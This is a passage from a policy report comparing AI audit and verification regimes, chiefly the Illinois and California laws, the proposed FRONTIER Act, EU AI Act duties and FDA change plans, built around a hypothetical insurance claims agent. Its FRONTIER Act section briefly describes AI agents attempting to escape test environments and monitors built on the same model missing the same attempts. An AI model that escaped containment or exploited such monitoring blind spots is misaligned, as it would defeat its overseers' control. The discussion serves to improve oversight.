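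On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would not cover the software firm or the insurer, but it might cover the company that supplies the claims agent's model.

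From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework and with the law's other transparency duties.

The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the law doesn't explicitly ban auditors from auditing their own advice. A consultancy could help write a developer's framework in 2027 and audit compliance with it in 2028. The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" might prevent this, but the law doesn't name the standards.

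The audit mainly checks conformance. The framework has to describe how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but the developer chooses those thresholds. If it chose one that no model is likely to reach, an auditor could still find that the developer had "substantially complied".

The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of material it removed. Officials who ask for the report also receive it with redactions, so they may be unable to judge whether the developer removed too much.

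Developers that break the Illinois law face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law doesn't set up a licence or register for auditors, so the state can't strike off an auditor or revoke its licence for poor work.

### California regulates auditors but doesn't require an audit

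California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor.

Under California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law, starting January 1, 2029. To register, an auditor only has to supply its contact details, any accreditations, its operating procedure, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. The state doesn't test auditors' competence, and the register must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement.

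The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any control that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee".
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit.
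- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing any company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. Under the final text, an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the company days later. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to be lenient, even if no one has mentioned a job.

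The self-review rule would probably stop the adviser from auditing the insurer, because the adviser designed the four controls for the insurer. If the software firm commissions the audit instead, it is less clear that the rule applies, because its wording is "for the auditee" and the adviser designed nothing for that firm. The general conflict-of-interest test should still exclude the adviser, though that would depend on someone's judgement.

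Auditors must also describe measures that would fix each fault they find, where appropriate. If an auditor recommends personal approval codes for night supervisors and the insurer adopts them, it is unclear whether the auditor has "materially designed" the control and so can't audit it the following year. The state could settle this by regulation.

Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their own profession's independence rules instead. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Other auditors who break the law can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general, but they first get a chance to contest the removal or correct the problem. The law also protects employees who report misconduct by the auditor they work for. Outsiders may otherwise have little evidence of such misconduct,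 because the audit report goes only to the audited company.

Under *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), the state has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO must have technical expertise, manage its conflicts of interest and be free from control by the company it assesses. It may accept payment from that company at market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The state must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that take into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor record-keeping and weak cybersecurity.

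Companies may have little reason to hire an IVO voluntarily. An earlier version of SB 813 would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the final version, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This change weakens the incentive to get verified, but it also gives companies less to gain from shopping for a lenient verifier.

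Other states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut's pilot of outcome standards could show whether companies will volunteer for verification. Virginia is studying the idea.

### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925) would require a conformance check of large developers and add an adequacy check for the largest. Its leading sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to committee on July 23, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

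The conformance check is a yearly **compliance audit** whose terms are nearly identical to Illinois's. It would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The auditor would report whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor would not need a licence.

The **IVO assessment** would apply only to developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. These developers would still need the yearly audit. The IVO would judge whether a developer's framework, management and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

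Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the IVO estimates a 1% chance each year that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected cost is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such chances accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree. Under the test, benefits to a model's customers can also outweigh dangers to people who never use it.

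Kalkar and colleagues would leave this kind of judgement to lawmakers, but the bill leaves it largely to a private firm whose methods the government would approve in advance.

### From licence to emergency order

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. An applicant would have to submit its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, its plan for keeping up with new technology and its procedure for prescribing corrective action. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

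The developer then hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including for models the developer uses only internally. The developer may impose security rules, but they must be narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO must describe any significant limit on its access in its report.

The IVO reports at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. IEEE's standard includes simultaneous delivery in full managerial independence because it stops a developer from withholding a bad report. However, the bill doesn't forbid the IVO from showing the developer a draft, so the two could still bargain before the official copy goes out.

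If the developer received a report on March 1, the deadlines would be:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| March 15 | The developer tells the IVO how it has responded, or will respond, to the recommended corrective actions |
| March 22 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, assuming the developer used its full 14 days |
| March 31 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

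The IVO must warn both parties within seven days if it decides, between regular reports, that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary, not the IVO, can stop the model, first with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then with a renewable final order of up to 90 days. The Secretary could also act without a referral from the IVO. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison. Separating the finding from the decision helps because a verifier might hesitate to make a finding that it knew would shut down a client's main product. Referring the matter to the Secretary is only a little easier, though.

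### When the IVO judges its own recommendations

The bill requires the independent verification organisation (IVO) to recommend the corrective actions needed to reach an acceptable level of risk. Within three weeks of doing so, the same IVO gives an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. If the developer has followed the recommendations exactly, the IVO can hardly find the response inadequate without criticising its own advice.

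Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring software misses one in ten attempts by AI agents to escape a test environment. The IVO recommends a second monitor, and the developer installs one built on the same model as the first, so the two are likely to miss many of the same attempts. Another firm checking the fix would probably ask which model the second monitor uses, but the IVO that recommended it may check only that it was installed.

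The rules on revoking IVOs' licences could make this worse. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrective actions, and that the developer failed to carry them out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to make good recommendations. But once it has made a bad one, admitting the mistake could give the Under Secretary grounds to revoke its licence.

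One reason to let the same firm do both jobs is that it already knows the system, while a newcomer could hardly reach an informed opinion in seven days. The government also sees both the recommendation and the later opinion, so it can compare them. In many cases the developer will respond in its own way, which leaves the IVO free to criticise the result.

As a partial remedy, the bill lets the Under Secretary order another assessment at any time to check earlier findings or see how well a developer has carried out corrective actions, and nothing prevents a different IVO from doing it. But these reassessments are optional, and an official with a small staff may order them mostly after something has gone wrong.

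Regulations could require a second IVO where a corrective action protects against an imminent or very large risk. In other cases, they could require IVOs to recommend results instead of designs. For example, an IVO that recommended "no more than one escape attempt in 100 goes unnoticed" could fail the second monitor without contradicting its own recommendation.

### Comparing the rules

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is so close to Illinois's that the table leaves it out.

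| | EU notified body | Illinois auditor | California registered auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted, with duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Enacted, with audits from January 2028 | Enacted, with registration from January 2029 | Bill |
| Who selects the verifier | The builder | The developer | Left open | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The builder | The developer | Left open | Not stated, but presumably the developer |
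| What the verifier checks | Whether the system and the builder's quality management meet the Act | Whether the developer follows the law and its own framework | Whether the company has the controls that state law requires | Whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Bar on prior advice | Yes | Not explicitly | Yes, if the auditor materially designed what it would audit | Left to regulations |
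| Who receives the report | The builder | The developer, then the state and the public, with redactions | The audited company | The government and the developer together, then the public, with redactions |
| Power to stop a system | The body can refuse a certificate, and authorities can order a system off the market | None | None | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model |
| Sanctions on the verifier | Loss of designation | None | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Loss of licence |

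The developer chooses the verifier under three of the four systems. None of the four assigns verifiers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did, and none separates the adviser from the builder. Under the Illinois law and the federal bill, the developer writes the framework it must follow, although the bill would let the government set minimum requirements for that framework.

### Are there enough verifiers and standards?

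The California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, which summarises public hearings, it argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that registering auditors without them would lead to uneven audits and distrust. The Transparency Coalition, which supports the law, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants who make companies' financial statements credible.

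The Chamber has a point, and SB 813 only partly addresses it. Under an earlier version, the state would have published its own standards, including an advanced one for systems that substantially exceed the minimum, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the enacted law, the state only identifies existing standards and considers them when it decides who qualifies as an IVO.

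But standards are unlikely to appear if everyone waits for them before auditing anything. A register would at least show who is doing audits and what methods they say they use. Buyers may still treat a registration number as proof of quality, despite the notice that it is not.

The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage of verifiers by delaying the duty to hire one. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. The duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. A single small firm qualifying would start the year for all of these developers, even though that firm might be their only choice. Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence, which could give lawmakers some warning.

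### The risk of capture

Regulators and verifiers can come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. Capture is a particular danger here because verifiers would have so few clients.

Suppose an IVO has three clients that each pay $5 million a year, and each would leave if it received a bad report. Losing its licence would cost the IVO all $15 million. Under the condition for honest reporting, a false pass loses money on average only if the chance of exposure is above one in three. An IVO with one client would lose its whole income whether it lost the client or the licence, so even certain exposure would give it no financial reason to be honest.

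Lawsuits could raise the cost of a false pass, but the bill would make IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and few firms would enter the market. But the immunity also covers carelessness. A cap on damages would protect IVOs from bankruptcy and still give them a reason to be careful.

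In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an article in the trade publication *Accounting Today*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep the material behind each assessment for five years, but it doesn't require developers to record their safety decisions as they make them. An IVO may therefore have to rely on what people remember or choose to write down later.

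Fathom (2026) welcomes the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification. The bill goes further than the state laws in important ways. An IVO must disclose its funding sources, the government sees its reports as soon as the developer does, and the IVO can lose its licence. But the bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. It doesn't bar IVOs from taking fees that depend on their findings, although it bars compliance auditors from doing so.

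The people who write the rules may have their own interests. Fathom was also the source of SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The working groups that advise California on IVOs must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know which tests are meaningful, and their rivalry may stop any one company from tailoring the rules to its own models. But the engineers could still agree on rules that all their companies can easily meet.

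OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. They may want outside scrutiny, or they may not expect an audit against their own frameworks to cause much trouble.

### Should federal law replace state law?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how companies use AI, protect children and apply general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as Illinois's and at frontier-safety laws in California and New York. AB 1405 and SB 813 might survive at least in part, because they mostly regulate auditors.

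The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of leading developers twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

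Supporters of a single federal law want to avoid what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork of state laws. A developer would gain little from five audits that check the same things in different formats, and each audit would need specialists, who are scarce. Newsom has also called for national rules, though he signed California's laws without waiting for them. Pritzker argued that states have to act because the federal government is unwilling to.

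Illinois already has a way to avoid duplication while keeping its own law. A developer can comply by following a federal law that the state has recognised as at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. If Congress passed a strong law, Illinois could accept federal audits in place of its own. It could also withdraw its recognition if Congress later weakened that law, an option it would lose under the FRONTIER Act.

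The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. Its limits on state law appear to apply as soon as it passes, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange a compliance audit. If Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by August 28. If the first IVO then received a licence on January 1, 2028, developers would not have to hire one until January 1, 2029. Existing state duties could be unenforceable for much of that time. Congress could close the gap by letting each state law stand until the matching federal duty begins.

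Senators have been negotiating a separate bill, a draft of which would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) reports that members of the incoming Congress showed interest in heavier regulation after the November elections, but that the president prefers light regulation and could veto a bill. Developers preparing for 2028 therefore have to plan for the Illinois audit without knowing whether a federal law will replace it first.

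## Verification after changes in operation

Illinois will require an annual audit, and an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would report at least every six months, but the software firm could change the claims agent at any time. The verifier's finding covers version 3.2.1 under the conditions of the October tests. Both the version and the conditions can change while the insurer's board still has the same report.

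### How a verified agent stops conforming

Nobody has to rebuild the agent for it to stop meeting the four controls.

| Change | What goes wrong | Who would probably see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The supplier swaps in a newer model, which treats "fine by me" as an approval | The software firm, if it reruns its tests after each update |
| Prompt edit | An engineer shortens the prompt to save money and deletes the rule that an approval must contain the claim number | The software firm, in its version history |
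| New tool | The insurer lets the agent book roofers. A $9,000 repair doesn't pass through the payment system, so nobody approves it | The insurer, when the roofer's invoice arrives |
| Wider permissions | An administrator fixes an outage by giving the agent's login extra rights, including the right to edit bank details | The insurer's IT department |
| Shift in inputs | After a hailstorm, supervisors dictate 40% of their replies, a kind the verifier barely tested | The insurer, from complaints and payment records |
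| Staff stop reading | Supervisors approve $6,000 claims in four seconds | The verifier, if it plants false claims. The insurer has the timings but may not look at them |

The verifier learns of most of these changes only if somebody tells it. Comparing digital fingerprints would reveal the edited prompt, but not the hailstorm or the careless supervisors, because neither changes the software.

A change to one system can also make another less reliable. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. The first system's supplier retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The second system has not changed, but it now receives scores unlike those it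 was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse. The claims agent would have the same weakness if it relied on a fraud score from another company.

### What the operator has to do

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for operators of high-risk systems. They probably won't bind the insurer, but they translate well to the claims agent:

- **Stay within the verified limits.** Operators must follow the builder's instructions for use. The insurer would also keep telephone claims away from the agent, since the verifier excluded them.
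- **Train staff.** The people overseeing a system need competence, training and authority. A night clerk has to know where the stop button is and that nobody will punish a false alarm.
- **Keep logs.** The minimum is generally six months. The insurer should keep them longer, because a yearly review might uncover a fraud that began 11 months earlier.
- **Report incidents.** After a serious incident, the operator must tell the builder first and then the authorities. Article 26 doesn't mention verifiers, so the insurer's contract should.
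- **Stop the system.** Operators must suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

Stopping the agent is easier if the insurer decides in advance what would justify it. With 2,000 large claims a month, an agent that wrongly released exactly 1 in 1,000 would average two unapproved payments a month and make six or more in fewer than 2% of months. Staff should investigate every unapproved payment, but six in a month would be a good reason to stop the agent.

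### When an operator takes on the builder's duties

Under Article 25, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an operator becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

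A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. The original builder must help the new builder with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

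Paying home-insurance claims isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a system whose purpose matches no listed use isn't high-risk under that list, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If the insurer edited the prompt so that the agent also set health-insurance premiums, which is a listed use, it would become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code.

CERRE imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants, adds video analysis and uses it to choose staff for promotion. These changes are probably a substantial modification. If the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off on a settings page, it is unclear whether that counts as one, even though it may change who gets hired.

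The more changes a builder foresees in its first assessment, the fewer will count as substantial later. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely the builder must describe these changes, so a builder might write only that it "may update the model". *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it was still working on in June 2026. The guidelines should require builders to describe each planned change precisely enough for someone to test it.

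CERRE also finds no direct duty on an operator to tell the original builder about a modification. The software firm could therefore keep sending updates to an agent that no longer resembles the one it tests. The insurer's contract should require each party to tell the other about changes.

### Deciding when to verify again

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | The verifier returns every October | A bad update in November can run for 11 months |
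| Change threshold | The software firm replaces the model | Inputs and staff habits can change without any change to the software |
| Incident | The agent makes six unapproved payments in a month | Somebody has to notice, and the money has already gone |
| Continuous monitoring | Reviewers check a random sample of payments every week | The monitor may not recognise the fault |

Suppose an update raises the share of wrongly released payments to 1 in 100, or 20 a month. If it arrives at a random time between yearly checks, it will run for six months and release 120 unapproved payments, on average, before the next check.

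A study of 950 AI medical devices authorised in the US through November 2024 found 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). This is some evidence for an early check after launch. But the 43% probably overstates how early problems appear, because the newest devices had not been on sale long enough for a late recall.

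Incident triggers are weakest when a system's performance declines slowly. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI, notes that the US database of device incidents can't capture gradual decline because such decline isn't a reportable event. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to warn of an outdated finding, but this rule has a similar limit because the IVO first has to learn that something has changed.

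Changes to the software should trigger most checks of the claims agent. Monitoring should cover storms and careless staff, and a yearly visit should cover whatever both have missed. The amount of monitoring can vary by control. Paragon Health Institute (2025) would concentrate surveillance of medical AI on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. By that reasoning, the insurer should check every week how the agent reads approval emails, but checking the permissions list is enough for the block on changes to bank details.

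### Changes that regulators approve in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A 2022 law lets the agency approve some later changes along with the device, through a **predetermined change control plan**. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts, which the insurer could copy:

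| Part | Contents | A version for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker plans, and how the changed device should perform | The software firm may add example emails to the prompt |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will handle data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand | The agent must wrongly release no payments in 2,995 new threads and recognise 98% of genuine approvals |
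| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | More examples may help the agent with unusual replies but make it easier to fool with forged ones |

A maker needs no new permission for changes that follow its plan. In an example from the FDA, an imaging system highlights possible cancers, and its plan allows faster processing if accuracy stays above a set level. The maker can release a version that is 20% faster and just as accurate straight to hospitals. It would need new permission for a version that works with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't cover doses. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it.

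The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, on test data from patients whose records were not used in training. For subgroups of patients, however, the updated version was compared with the previous version, which could allow performance to decline slowly over many updates. If each of ten updates raised a subgroup's error rate by a tenth, the last version would make 2.6 times as many errors in that subgroup as the first.

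Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Public records for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). One obstacle may be that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, a limit that *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* describes.

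The software firm would have the same difficulty, because it can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. It could still specify tests for any new model, but those would cover only the hazards it knows about today. Under a plan, the maker also runs the tests itself, so an outsider has checked the method but not each result.

### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for a system from responsibility for running it. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that can travel without anyone on board to take control also needs a **licensed operator** to oversee it.

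The self-driving entity is responsible if a driverless taxi runs a red light after a software update, and the operator is responsible if the taxi breaks down in a tunnel and nobody in the control room reacts. By analogy, the software firm would be responsible for an agent that misreads emails, and the insurer for supervisors who approve claims without reading them. One company could be both self-driving entity and operator, but it would still have two sets of duties.

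Most of this system is not yet in operation. The government can't authorise vehicles until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and its consultation on a draft ran until September 9, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). In 2025, ministers postponed full operation from 2026 to late 2027.

One part, a permit scheme for driverless passenger services, has been in force since May 15, 2026. The government grants the permits, but services in London also need the consent of the city's transport authority, which had not said when it would publish its guidance, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3 under ordinary private-hire rules, with a licensed driver in every car. Popa reports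 in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that no operator there had completed the first stage of the permit process. Test cars in the city still had safety drivers in mid-October, according to Wolmar's *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026). So nobody can say yet whether dividing the duties this way makes roads safer.

### Who should hold the monitoring data?

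The insurer's logs could show that supervisors approve claims in four seconds, but the insurer would be reporting on its own staff. The verifier most needs to see the disputed claims, and the insurer might leave these out of the data for a respectable reason, such as that its lawyers are still working on them.

If the software firm runs the monitor instead, shared error is a bigger danger. Suppose that in one month the agent releases 20 of 2,000 large payments without approval. The firm's monitor reads the emails with the same model and catches a tenth of the mistakes, roughly the share that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed for such a pair. The insurer sees two bad payments in 2,000, which appears to meet the verified limit of 1 in 1,000, although the true rate is ten times higher.

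The problem grows if the builder also uses the monitor to choose updates, because the builder may pick a version that scores better on the monitor without working better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses this risk in medical AI where language models act as judges. It proposes independent clinical evaluation of updates that a judge has selected, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether its proposals are practical.

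The verifier could instead draw its own sample of 300 large payments a month from the bank's records and compare each with the supervisor's original email. A sample of that size would very probably include at least one of the 20. People should read the emails, because a script that looks for the claim number and the word "approve" would accept "do not approve claim 4471". At two minutes per payment, this takes ten hours a month.

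Claim files contain private information, but the verifier needs only the payment and the email. A subtler risk is that the insurer starts relying on the sample to catch bad payments. The verifier would then be running one of the controls and have to judge its own work at the next verification.

### Would constant re-verification stop useful fixes?

If the software firm updates the agent every week and a full verification costs $200,000, verifying every update would cost $10.4 million a year. It would also delay repairs. If someone finds a forged email that fools the agent, spending two weeks verifying the fix gives fraudsters two more weeks to use it. Builders may respond by changing the agent as little as possible. The cost of reassessment already leads many makers of medical AI to sell models that never change.

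CERRE therefore wants routine updates to stay outside the EU's rules on substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that, supported or contributed to its series of papers. But CERRE suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a large one. Even after a substantial modification, EU product guidance doesn't require builders to repeat tests on parts the change didn't affect.

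The insurer could sort changes to the claims agent in a similar way:

| Check | Changes | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Screen colours and layout | The software firm logs the change, and the verifier later inspects a random tenth of these | None |
| Planned test | Example emails added to the prompt | The software firm runs the agreed tests on new threads from the verifier | Less than a day |
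| Targeted check | A new model, tool or permission, or any other prompt edit | The verifier retests every control that the change could affect | About three days |
| Full verification | A new type of claim, a new payment route or a higher approval threshold | The adviser reviews the controls, and the verifier then tests the whole agent | At least two weeks |

Suppose a system has 52 updates in a year. Thirty need only a record, 16 need a planned test at $1,000 each, five need a targeted check at $15,000 each, and one needs a full verification at $200,000. The total is $291,000, less than 3% of the cost of fully verifying all 52 updates.

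Urgent fixes need an exception. A change that only restricts what the agent can do, such as sending every payment to a person for review, could go live at once, with the verifier checking it afterwards. Customers may wait longer for their money, so the exception should expire after a week.

The software firm would save money by putting a change in too low a category. The insurer can limit this by basing the category on which component changed and giving the verifier the fingerprints to compare. The firm should also report every failed test. Otherwise it could try 16 slightly different prompts, each with a 5% chance of passing, and have a 56% chance that at least one would pass.

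Some triggers have to come from the insurer. Dictated replies made up 1% of the original test, so the insurer could order a targeted check once they exceed 5% of real replies. It could also have the verifier plant false claims in the approval queue every three months, on dates the supervisors don't know.
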